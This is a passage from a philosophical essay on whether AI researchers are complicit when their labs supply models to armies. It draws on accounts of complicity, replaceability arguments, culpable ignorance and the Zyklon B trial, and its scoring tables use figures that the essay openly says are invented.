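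Oderberg's reasoning also applies to an employee who wants to leave a military project but worries that a colleague will have to take her place. When a pacifist registers as a conscientious objector, the army may draft someone else, but Oderberg doesn't think the pacifist has thereby helped the war. Opting out normally takes a person away from the act. By the same reasoning, the employee can ask for a transfer without becoming complicit in what her replacement does.

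Criminal law is also divided over intention. Kutz explains that in Britain a person can be an accomplice if he knew his acts would tend to help the crime, while the dominant American rule requires that he meant to help it. The reluctant researcher would be safer under the American rule, though neither rule settles whether she is morally complicit.

Intention alone does not reliably distinguish the researcher from her chief executive. He may want revenue and an army that wins, yet still be horrified by an unlawful strike, which would make him a material cooperator too. Oderberg can distinguish them by how close each was to the strike and how much the army needed each. Oderberg admits there is no sharp line between permissible and impermissible help, and he advises anyone in doubt to play safe.

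### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to combine these considerations into a single formula. They argue that blame for complicity depends on the badness of the wrong, the contributor's responsibility, the size of her contribution, and how far she shares the principal's purpose. They were thinking of people such as doctors who treat torture victims so that the torture can continue, and aid workers in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by the people who had carried out the genocide.

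Badness refers to the wrong itself, not to the guilt of the person who commits it. In one example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam deserves more blame. Similarly, an officer who orders a strike because of a false report may be largely innocent, but the deaths still count in full in judging the people who knowingly wrote the false report.

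Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the act she contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, she bears no blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives the example of a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint and is complicit in the robbery but blameless. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her is also complicit, and the threat excuses her less than a gun would.

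Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, would reject the description of the teller, because he holds that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "complicit". Lepora and Goodin's usage is more convenient here, because it lets someone admit that her work contributed to a wrong before anyone has decided whether to blame her.

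Their third factor, contribution, covers much of what Gardner and Oderberg discuss. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any realistic version of events. The summary's example is smuggling a rifle past security to an assassin. A contribution is potentially essential if the wrong would have needed it in only some versions, as with a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. The weight of a contribution also depends on how late in the chain it comes, whether the contributor can reverse it, and whether she helped make the plan or only followed it. The AI contracts differ in reversibility. Anthropic cannot alter or withdraw a model once it is on a classified network, while OpenAI says it can update its filters and end its contract.

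Someone whose act is part of the wrong itself is a co-principal, while someone who only contributes to the wrong is complicit, even if the contribution is essential. The summary treats a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to the harm that others do with it. It treats consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Any OpenAI engineers who work inside American combatant commands could be contributors or co-principals.

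Shared purpose is the last factor. A contributor can deserve blame without it, but Lepora and Goodin think she is worse if she approves of the wrong and wants what the wrongdoer wants. The summary turns the four factors into an equation:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The equation matches the book's verbal account. Responsibility multiplies both halves, so a person with no responsibility gets no blame. Shared purpose adds to the total, so a reluctant contributor can still deserve some blame. The result is only the blame for the contribution itself, and Lepora and Goodin think contributing to a wrong is sometimes the right choice because it prevents something worse.

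### Four employees at one laboratory

The table applies the equation to four people at the laboratory that supplied the model for the unlawful strike. All the numbers are invented. Badness is 10 for everyone because the strike is the same. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, and shared purpose runs from 0 to 10.

| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
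| Engineer on an unrelated product | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Pretraining researcher | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Engineer who alters filters for the military | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Executive who signs the contract | 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 10 |

The filter engineer scores 4.5. Her responsibility (0.9) times the badness of the strike (10) times her contribution (0.4) is 3.6, and her responsibility times her shared purpose (1) adds 0.9. Her responsibility is high because she knows who the customer is and what it asked for. She gets a 1 for shared purpose because she wants the analysts to get the answers they need, though she doesn't want anyone to break the law. The executive gets a 3 for shared purpose because he wants the army to use the model widely and to succeed with it.

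The engineer on the unrelated product scores close to zero. Her tiny contribution might be a piece of code that the military version happens to share. If her work had no effect on that version, she would be an associate, not a contributor.

Nobody can measure a contribution of 0.05, so the exact scores mean little, but their order is more reliable. If her responsibility score stayed the same, the pretraining researcher would need a contribution of 0.75 to match the filter engineer, which is more than the executive's. Someone who thinks the table greatly understates her complicity could therefore still rank her third.

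If these numbers are roughly right, a person's job at the company affects her blame more than whether she works there. If the pretraining researcher agreed to move to the filter team, her score could rise from 0.3 to 4.5, so refusing the transfer would avoid far more blame than resigning from her present job. The scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so hiring another hundred researchers would not reduce the executive's blame.

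### Where the equation fails

The second half of the equation does not include contribution. A man who has never worked for the laboratory or helped the army might hear about the plan for the strike and strongly hope that it succeeds. If his responsibility is 1 and his shared purpose is 10, he scores 10, the same as the executive. Yet he is not complicit by Lepora and Goodin's own definition, since *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) describes involvement without any causal effect as less than complicity.

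They could answer that responsibility here means responsibility for a contribution. The man contributed nothing, so his responsibility and his score are both 0. This resolves his case but not that of the engineer on the unrelated product. If she has the same enthusiasm for the strike, her responsibility is still 0.6 and her contribution still 0.005, but her score rises from 0.03 to 6.03. By this measure, she deserves more blame than the engineer who altered the filters, almost entirely because of what she privately hopes.

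Part of the problem comes from the invented scale. If shared purpose ran from 0 to 1, the enthusiast would score 0.63, still twice the pretraining researcher's score, even though the researcher's contribution is ten times as large.

The second half also omits badness, so fully sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much to a person's score as fully sharing the purpose of a massacre. If the strike turned out to be justified, its badness would be 0, but the executive would still score 3 for complicity in something that was not wrong.

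A better equation would let shared purpose increase the blame for a contribution without creating any blame by itself. One could multiply responsibility, badness and contribution as before, then raise the result by up to 100% according to shared purpose. The executive's 3 out of 10 for shared purpose would add 30%, giving him 9.1, and the filter engineer would score 3.96. The order of the four employees would not change. The enthusiast on the unrelated product would score only 0.06, and the man who only hoped for the strike would score 0. One could still condemn him for wanting civilians to die, which is a fault in itself, without calling him complicit.

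### Where safety researchers fall

The same research can make a model both safer and more useful to an army. Some safety researchers teach models to follow instructions exactly and to stop inventing facts, which intelligence analysts also want. Anthropic refuses to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare because the model isn't reliable enough, so a researcher who makes it more reliable weakens the company's reason for refusing. Other safety researchers decide which requests a model should decline, and the skills used to teach refusals can also be used to remove them. The filter engineer in the table could easily belong to a safety team.

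Whether a safety team's work does more good than harm can depend on how the army responds to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers use a model for 1,000 strikes a year and that 10% of them, or 100, hit the wrong people. The team then cuts the error rate to 4%. If the officers change nothing else, there will be 40 mistaken strikes a year, and the team will have prevented 60. If they trust the improved model so much that they use it for 3,000 strikes, there will be 120. The team's work will then have led to 20 more mistaken strikes a year, even though each strike is less likely to hit the wrong people.

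Lepora and Goodin's equation doesn't allow negative contributions, so one has to compare what happens with and without the research before assigning a number to its contribution. Gardner would also need to know how the research affected the army's decisions. Kutz would care more about which project the team had joined. A team that helps the military version pass the Pentagon's approval tests is part of a military project, even if its work makes that version safer, but this is less obvious for a team that tests a model before its public release.

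Oderberg would treat a safety researcher who wants fewer people to die as a material cooperator at most. But he thinks someone with a prior duty to act, such as a police officer on duty, needs a graver reason for allowing a harm than someone without one. A safety researcher whose job is to prevent misuse arguably has such a duty, so she would need a better reason than a pretraining researcher for ignoring signs that a customer was misusing the model.

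Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, takes a stricter view of people who try to make a wrong less bad. She considers someone who advises a violent criminal to shoot only at his victim's legs. The adviser means well, but he intends the criminal to do something that is still wrong, so Watt counts the advice as formal cooperation, which no motive can justify. She distinguishes this from telling the criminal what not to do. By her reasoning, a safety researcher could tell an army not to bomb an apartment block, or build a filter that blocked the request, but could not help plan a smaller attack that was also unlawful.

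Watt's rule is clear, but following it leaves victims worse off. A man who survives with a wounded leg has good reason to be glad that the criminal took the advice. Lepora and Goodin would say that the adviser contributed to the shooting and may have been right to do so. Engineers who work alongside military planners do have to choose between these views, but few safety researchers will, because most improve general models rather than advise on particular attacks.

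### The implicated subject

Some critics think it is a mistake to start with one person's share in one wrong. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia start with the whole system that produces AI weapons. They use Michael Rothberg's (2019) category of the "implicated subject", a person who helps sustain such a system, or merely inherits or enjoys its advantages, without controlling it.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that AI researchers fit this description because their field has grown close to the armed forces. The Pentagon has paid for AI research since the 1960s. Between 2022 and 2023, the potential value of its AI-related spending rose from $269 million to about $4.3 billion, which was 95% of the federal total. Large technology companies, which increasingly work with armies, contribute about a quarter of the publications at academic AI conferences. Researchers at Helsing, a German company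 that makes AI-enabled drones, have also co-written papers at major conferences. Other researchers gain grants, salaries, travel and status from the same system.

This draws attention to people who score very low on the equation. A professor may never take military money, yet train students who go on to work for weapons companies. It would be hard to connect her with any particular strike, so her score for each one would be close to zero. But if every professor stopped training such students, the companies would struggle to find staff.

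One objection is that the idea spreads responsibility too widely to guide anyone. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia themselves write that most people are implicated in some system of oppression, past or present. The professor, the pretraining researcher and the filter engineer are all implicated subjects, so the label doesn't show which of them has more reason to resign. Resigning doesn't remove the label, because a researcher who leaves keeps the savings and reputation she gained from the work, and her methods remain in use.

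Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia can reply that they use the idea to ask what each person could do to change the system, not to assign blame, and that they expect the answers to differ. A tenured professor may have real influence over which partners a university accepts, while an international student may take a greater risk by joining a protest. The two authors decline to make recommendations that apply equally to everyone.

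Reynolds, in *Complicity as Political Rhetoric*, argues that the concept of complicity is too slippery for precise analysis, and that its value lies in persuading people to notice their connection with a harm. He asks whether someone who votes for lower taxes is complicit in the poverty that follows from cuts in public spending. He thinks people settle such questions by political argument, and that no definition will replace that argument.

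The pretraining researcher whose manager offers her a place on the filter team can make progress on her decision by asking what she would add, how close it would be to the harm, and whether she could take it back. Reynolds is right that no formula will end the argument over military AI, but this researcher's problem is narrower. Calling her an implicated subject doesn't help her choose, because she would be one in either job. The term is more useful for decisions that researchers make together, such as whether a conference should accept sponsorship from a drone manufacturer. A single attendee bears a negligible share of the blame for any drone strike and would change very little by staying away, but the attendees as a group could refuse the money.

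## Does it matter that someone else would do the job?

A researcher who turns down a place on the filter team will probably hear that her manager has other candidates. If one of them does the same work, the army gets the same filters, and she seems to have given up an interesting job for nothing. Her replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether replaceability excuses anything, often using the case of a chemist called George.

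### George and the weapons laboratory

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he says the laboratory will carry on without George, and the post would otherwise go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously.

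Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces, so they should tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, but his objection doesn't depend on how terrible George would feel. By utilitarian standards George would have done nothing wrong, so a consistent utilitarian would have to call his guilt irrational and would give it little or no weight.

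The objection is about who decides what George does with his life. People build their lives around commitments, such as abolishing chemical weapons, and act on them. Utilitarians treat George's commitment as one satisfaction among many, which he must give up whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better total. Here he must take the job because his rival would do it with more zeal. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions. He thinks each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and that utilitarians cannot make sense of this.

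Integrity does not always outweigh the consequences. In Williams's second example, an army captain tells a visiting botanist that if he shoots one of twenty captive villagers, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams supposes the botanist should probably shoot but denies that the answer is obvious. An AI researcher's position is usually closer to George's, because no identifiable group of people will die if she turns down a job.

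Integrity also protects only the commitments a person already has. A researcher who has never thought about military work has no conviction to betray, and one who cares deeply about defending her country might betray hers by refusing. George's example can therefore explain why a particular researcher should not let a colleague's zeal override her convictions, but not why the colleague should share them.

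### The case against clean hands

Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). As a consequentialist, Glover judges acts by their outcomes. He admits that the excuse "someone else would do it" seems to justify far too much, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or supervise a gas chamber. But he thinks that in most real cases the outcomes do differ once we count side effects.

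If George refuses, he may find useful research to do elsewhere, which the rival probably wouldn't have looked for. Colleagues who respect George may think better of weapons research if he joins it, and a little worse of it if he turns it down on principle. The rival wouldn't affect their views by missing out on the job, because he would only complain about the job market. By refusing, George can also campaign against the laboratory without looking like a hypocrite. If he joined and secretly worked as slowly as he could, he would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine that sort of dishonesty to one part of their lives.

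Side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job, and in that case Glover thinks he should take it. If he still refused, Glover thinks, he would be protecting his own moral purity in a way that leaves other people worse off. Glover compares him to a wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whom an angel uses an onion to pull out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover adds that we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to do something terrible and still think he made the wrong decision.

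This criticism is stronger against the botanist than against George. If the botanist refuses to shoot, nineteen people die who could have lived. If George refuses, his family suffers and the research moves faster, but it is much less certain that anybody dies as a result.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies the consequentialist argument to whole careers. MacAskill thinks it is often better to take a well-paid job in a morally controversial business and give much of the money away than to take a harmless job that pays less. His examples of such businesses include companies involved in the arms industry. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because there are much stronger moral reasons against them that do not depend on outcomes.

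His best example is an engineer at a petrochemical company. Somebody else would take her job if she turned it down, so she makes nobody worse off unless she causes more carbon dioxide emissions than that person would have. If she also gives generously to the poor, the people most at risk from climate change should want her to take the job.

MacAskill admits that a financial trader is harder to defend. Her trades may harm people whom another trader would have left alone, so she cannot say that everyone affected is at least as well off as if someone else had taken the job. An AI researcher who works on targeting is more like the trader. A different researcher would have produced a slightly different model, which might have selected a different building as a target. Even if the total number of deaths is the same, some of the dead would have lived if she had not taken the job. MacAskill could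 still defend her if she caused less harm overall than her replacement would have, or if the harm was a side effect and she did far more good with her salary.

MacAskill accepts, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George. But he thinks many graduates have no deep commitment against a controversial job, or have one that rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient on purpose, and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Few employees could copy Schindler, because he controlled his factories and knew whom he was saving, while a pretraining researcher doesn't control who uses the model or what they use it for.

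### The arithmetic of a replacement

Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of useful work a year, and her laboratory takes three months to fill her post when she leaves. The laboratory loses 0.25 units while the post is vacant. If her replacement is 90% as productive, it loses another 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075 units, over the rest of the year. Its total loss in the first year is 0.325 units, about a third of what she would have produced.

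A replacement who produces 120% of her output makes up most of the work lost during the vacancy within the year, so the laboratory loses only 0.10 units. It breaks even after eighteen months and is 0.10 units ahead after two years. George's rival is this kind of replacement. The table also includes two cases in which good people are hard to find.

| Replacement's output | Length of vacancy | Loss in first year | Loss over two years |
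|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 3 months | 0.10 | 0.10 gained |
| 90% | 3 months | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| 60% | 12 months | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| No replacement | Permanent | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The last row may describe some AI laboratories better than it seems to. The replaceability argument assumes a fixed number of posts and a queue of people who could fill them. A laboratory has no fixed number of posts if it hires every researcher who meets its standard. The next good applicant would have been hired anyway, so she doesn't replace a researcher who declines a job or leaves, and the laboratory stays one researcher smaller than it would have been.

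The careers organisation 80,000 Hours helped popularise the argument, then retreated from it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises readers that if they are a good fit for a job, they are probably not especially replaceable, and suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A researcher could ask her manager the same question about the filter team. She would learn more from an answer such as "we'd delay the project until spring" than from any general theory about the job market.

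Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between one person and her replacement, because the replacement also leaves a job that somebody else fills, and so on down a chain. Suppose the researcher's laboratory hires from a second laboratory with its own Pentagon contract, which hires from a third, which hires a new graduate. If each post stays empty for three months, the three laboratories together lose 0.75 units to vacancies, rather than the 0.25 lost by the first laboratory alone. However, the industry gains a researcher to make up for the one who left if the graduate would otherwise have designed video games.

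These units measure useful work, most of which may have nothing to do with war. If 5% of that work goes to military uses that the researcher thinks are wrong, a loss of 0.325 units takes only about 0.016 units from those uses. The other 0.309 comes from everything else, including tools for students and hospital administrators. Refusing to join the filter team is more targeted, because any delay it causes affects only the military version.

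The same subtraction applies to the good a person does. MacAskill imagines a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. A researcher who says that her replaceability makes her effect on air strikes negligible has to discount her effect on medical research in the same way. She can claim to be replaceable for the harm but essential for the good only if she can name something good that she would do and her replacement wouldn't.

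This arithmetic leaves out the information a resignation can reveal. A researcher who resigns and explains publicly how the military version differs from the ordinary one may tell legislators something they did not know, and her replacement cannot undo that. Even if he is 20% more productive than she was, her departure may reduce the harm by more than his extra work increases it. A quiet resignation, or one that repeats what newspapers have already reported, has no such effect.

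### When each person makes almost no difference

Researchers are hardest to replace when they leave together, even if each could truthfully have said beforehand that she was easy to replace. Suppose that ten resign in the same week, and the laboratory quickly finds four replacements who are each 90% as productive but needs a year to fill the other six posts. In the first year, it loses 1.3 units from the four posts it fills quickly and 6 from the others, for a total of 7.3. If the ten had left at different times and the laboratory had quickly found a similar replacement each time, it would have lost 3.25.

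In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explains why that would not settle the matter. He considers two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Like Lawson's three attackers, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also thinks that a person who has done the best she can alone should ask whether she belongs to a group that could have done better, and whether she could have persuaded it to. A researcher who correctly works out that her own resignation would achieve nothing still has to consider what she and her colleagues could achieve together.

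Some people argue that their effect is too small to matter, which is a different excuse from saying someone else would do the job. Glover answers the first excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They return a week later but feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice any one theft, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover says each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, which is as bad as stealing one lunch.

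The effect of the researcher's improvement may be spread just as thinly. If it changes the result of only one strike in a thousand, and the army carries out 3,000 strikes, it changes the results of three. But the bandit story doesn't show that refusing makes a difference when someone else would do the job. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans only if no other bandit takes his place.

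Small chances can matter, just as small effects can. Parfit considers a voter with a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of her vote is twice the average benefit to one person, which could easily justify the effort of voting. Similarly, if a resignation had a one in 1,000 chance of persuading a laboratory to cancel a contract that would lead to 2,000 unlawful deaths, it would save two lives in expectation. These numbers are invented, and a researcher who wants to resign could easily choose numbers that exaggerate the benefit.

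Julia Nefsky doubts that small chances can solve the whole problem, because sometimes a single act has no chance of changing anything. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016), she argues that an act can help to bring something about even if it makes no difference. Many voters in a large election see their vote as a small step towards victory without ever thinking that it might decide the result, and she thinks they are right to see it that way. In her 2017 paper "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", she adds that an act can help only if the outcome might still not happen, at least partly because too few people act in that way.

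*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) illustrates the idea with a case from Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only one extra drop, but the pints still help because the men's relief depends on how many people contribute. If a machine is certain to fill the cart anyway, however, the men will get the same amount of water whatever anyone does. Nefsky calls the first case open and the second closed.

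The title of Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* raises an objection to Nefsky's view. If the thirsty men will feel the same with or without my pint, it is hard to see why I should care that pouring it in counts as help. Nefsky's view matches how people think about joint efforts, but someone who cares only about results may find that it redescribes the problem without solving it.

If Nefsky is right, a researcher's post may be certain to be filled, because a candidate is waiting, while it is still open whether the laboratory can go on doing military work. That may depend on how many people refuse to take part. Nefsky thinks that in such cases people have an imperfect duty, which means they must help enough of the time but need not help every time. This suits smaller choices, such as whether to join a demonstration for the Pentagon or sign a letter of protest. It is harder to apply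 to resignation, because a person can't resign on some occasions and not on others.

### Why a replacement does not remove complicity

Nefsky warns against confusing these group cases with George's. In the group cases, enough people acting differently could still prevent the harm, and the question is why any one of them should act differently. In George's case, the weapons research will continue at least as fast without him. Answering the question about group cases does not tell him whether he has a reason not to be a cause of something that will happen anyway.

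Suppose an engineer on the filter team knows one morning that another engineer is ready to take her job. At noon he accepts a job at a hospital, and nobody else is qualified to replace her. Resigning would now delay the military version much more than it would have that morning. But she does the same work in the afternoon as she did in the morning, for the same customer and with the same knowledge. If the army later uses the whole day's work in an unlawful strike, it would be strange to say that only her afternoon's work made her complicit.

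Several accounts of complicity support that judgement. Kutz would hold her accountable for the whole day because she took part throughout, and Gardner would do so because the army used her help. Oderberg, and Lepora and Goodin, would give some weight to the change at noon because the army needed her more afterwards. None of them would clear her for the morning just because another engineer was available.

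A different part of Parfit's theory doesn't show that the engineer isn't complicit. Parfit says that when a group harms someone, its members are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the commander could have called off the strike, that group is the commander alone, which excludes the engineer. It also excludes the executive who sold the army the model and an analyst who knowingly gave the commander false information. The test may identify the principal, but complicity concerns the people who helped him, so they need a different test.

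A strict consequentialist can reject all this and say that the right choice is whichever has the better outcome. That position is consistent, but it conflicts with duties that most people accept. A doctor who refuses to sign a false death certificate has done the right thing even if a colleague then signs it. Likewise, an engineer who has promised to report misuse of a model should report it even if everyone who might replace her would keep quiet.

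The two judgements can also conflict. If George takes the post and slows the research, fewer people may die than if he had refused, but he will still have helped make the weapons that kill those who do die.

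## How much must a researcher know, and does ignorance excuse?

George knew that the laboratory made chemical and biological weapons. People who train language models usually know much less about where their work goes, and some don't even know that their employer has a military customer. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the classified agreement, because Google never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed one.

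### Three things to know

A contributor may not know that her work serves the military, how the military uses it, or that this use is wrong. A Gemini researcher who has never heard of the agreement doesn't know that her work serves the military. A colleague who has read about the agreement knows that much, but not whether officers use the model to schedule lorry repairs or to choose targets. Someone else may know that officers approve the model's targets after a few seconds' thought, and see nothing wrong with that.

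Lepora and Goodin would completely excuse any of these researchers, but only if she could not have known the missing fact or nobody could reasonably have expected her to know it. The researcher who had never heard of the agreement had a good excuse while Google was negotiating in private, but a weaker one once newspapers had reported the deal and hundreds of her colleagues had signed a letter about it.

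Philosophers disagree most about people who know all the facts but misjudge them morally. Gideon Rosen, in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), considers a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where nobody questioned slavery, and doubts that we can blame him for failing to see what was wrong with it. Elizabeth Harman replies in "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011) that people often hold such beliefs because they don't care enough about those they harm, which is itself a fault. An AI researcher can hardly use the slaveholder's excuse, since people in her office argue about military work. But if she has studied a war carefully and wrongly concluded that it is just, she has a better excuse than a colleague who never asked whether it was.

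### Culpable and wilful ignorance

Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for it. In Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby goes blind. He would have known the danger if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. He does his best when he treats the baby, so his mistake was failing to read the journal beforehand. It is hard to say whether he deserves blame for the blindness or only for not keeping up with his reading.

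An engineer resembles this doctor if she prepares the military version of a model for approval without reading the customer's description of what it is for. Reading that description is part of her job. A pretraining researcher has less reason to read it, and her employer may not let her.

Wilful ignorance, which means avoiding a fact because one suspects what it would show, is worse. Suppose a customer buying a ladder starts to explain that the family on the corner is away until Sunday, and the shop assistant interrupts to say she would rather not hear. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that such a person can be treated as though she knew only if she believes the fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

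An employee who skips a briefing on military customers because she finds briefings dull meets neither condition. One who sees an email headed "civilian casualties", deletes it unread and asks to leave the mailing list probably meets both. She may not be quite as bad as a colleague who reads the email and carries on, because she might have stopped if she had read it, but she chose not to find out whether she would have to stop. An employee who would gladly look but can't because the records are classified is not wilfully ignorant.

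### Knowing only of a risk

Most researchers think that a customer might do something terrible with the model, which is less than knowledge but more than complete ignorance. Suppose a laboratory has ten military and police customers, and a researcher gives each a 5% chance of seriously misusing the model in a year. If the chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. With a hundred such customers, the chance is over 99%. She could then be almost certain that somebody is misusing her work and still have little reason to suspect any particular customer.

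Knowing that someone will misuse a product can't be enough for complicity, or everyone who makes kitchen knives would be complicit in murder. What a supplier knows about a particular customer matters more. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies that allegedly knew the group used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no special connection with the attack. A pretraining researcher can make a similar defense because her work goes to everyone, but a company can't if it negotiates a contract with one army and adjusts its filters for that army.

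The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. A 5% chance that a customer will bomb a hospital may be a reason to stop selling to it, while the same chance that it will send spam is not. In criminal law, recklessness means consciously taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 20% chance of unlawful strikes, and could reduce it by insisting on a test that would delay the product by two weeks. She is reckless if she says nothing because she wants to go on holiday.

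A researcher can be reckless without being complicit. Suppose two researchers at rival laboratories have the same evidence, both estimate the risk at 20%, and both carry on. One army later commits a massacre with the help of the first laboratory's model, while the army using the second laboratory's model never does anything wrong. Only the first researcher contributed to a wrong, so only she can be complicit. But if her decision was reckless, so was the second researcher's, since neither could have known in advance which army would commit a massacre.

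### The Zyklon B trial

The best-known trial of suppliers who sold a product with ordinary uses took place before a British military court in Hamburg in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, records that the prosecution charged three men with supplying poison gas knowing full well that it would kill Allied nationals held in concentration camps. The crime was genocide, and nothing publicly known about the AI companies' customers resembles it. But the legal question was how much a supplier must know and control before he is guilty of what his customer does.

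Bruno Tesch owned the firm Tesch and Stabenow. His deputy, Karl Weinbacher, had full authority to run it when Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. The firm dealt in Zyklon B, which was almost entirely prussic acid. Armies and hospitals needed it to kill lice. Another company made the gas and sent it directly to customers, but Tesch's firm was the exclusive agent for it east of the Elbe. The SS bought Zyklon B for the camps. By early 1944, according to the prosecutor, nearly two tons a month were going to Auschwitz.

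The prosecutor admitted that Tesch had very little direct knowledge of how the SS used the gas, because the SS worked in secret, so the prosecution's case depended on what Tesch had heard and written. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, said that in 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the files. According to Sehm, the report said that army leaders had complained that burying the Jews they had shot was becoming unhygienic, and had proposed using prussic acid instead. Tesch suggested releasing the gas in a closed room, as he did with vermin, and offered to train the SS. Sehm said he copied the details onto a piece of paper but burned it the next day on a friend's advice.

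Two stenographers gave supporting evidence. Erna Biagini remembered a report that said Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Anna Uenzelmann said that Tesch came back from Berlin in about June 1942 and told her that people were being gassed with Zyklon B. He seemed as horrified as she was.

Tesch denied all of this. His lawyer argued that a careful man would not have left a state secret where any typist could read it. He also argued that selling a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if Tesch had known something about the killing. Weinbacher's lawyer made the good point that killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so the gas used for murder would have been a small part of the deliveries, and nobody reading the accounts would have noticed it.

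The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused had known what it was for. He thought the strongest part of the prosecution's case was Tesch's character, since such a careful owner must have known every detail of his business. He acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of what Weinbacher knew. He said that Drosihn was innocent, whatever he had known, if he was too junior to influence or prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz.

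The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn. At sentencing, Tesch's lawyer said the SS would have got its way without his client. The court sentenced both men to death, and they were hanged.

The court gave no reasons, so we have to infer what it found decisive from the charge and the Judge Advocate's advice. On that reading, knowledge of the killing and influence over the gas supply were enough to convict, but only together. The prosecution did not have to prove that Tesch wanted anyone to die, and Uenzelmann's evidence even suggested that the killing appalled him. The gas's ordinary uses did not protect Tesch once the court believed he knew it was also being used to kill people.

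Drosihn's acquittal is less certain evidence than it looks. He said he had learned about the gassing only after Germany's surrender, and the court may simply have believed him. Weinbacher's conviction is the most troubling part of the case. He was hanged, and the court seems to have relied on the weak inference that anyone in his job must have known.

In an AI company, the executives who choose customers and sign contracts are in the position of Tesch and Weinbacher. A pretraining researcher, who has no say over who gets the model, is closer to Drosihn. The engineer who alters filters for the army falls between them, because she doesn't decide whether the army gets the model but helps decide what it will do for the army.

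The Judge Advocate's advice also shows how far legal guilt can differ from moral blame. Suppose Drosihn had known everything and kept inspecting the firm's delousing chambers for his salary. He would still have been legally innocent under the influence test. Yet few people would think he had behaved well, and Kutz would probably count him as a participant in the firm's business.

### Knowledge, direction and purpose

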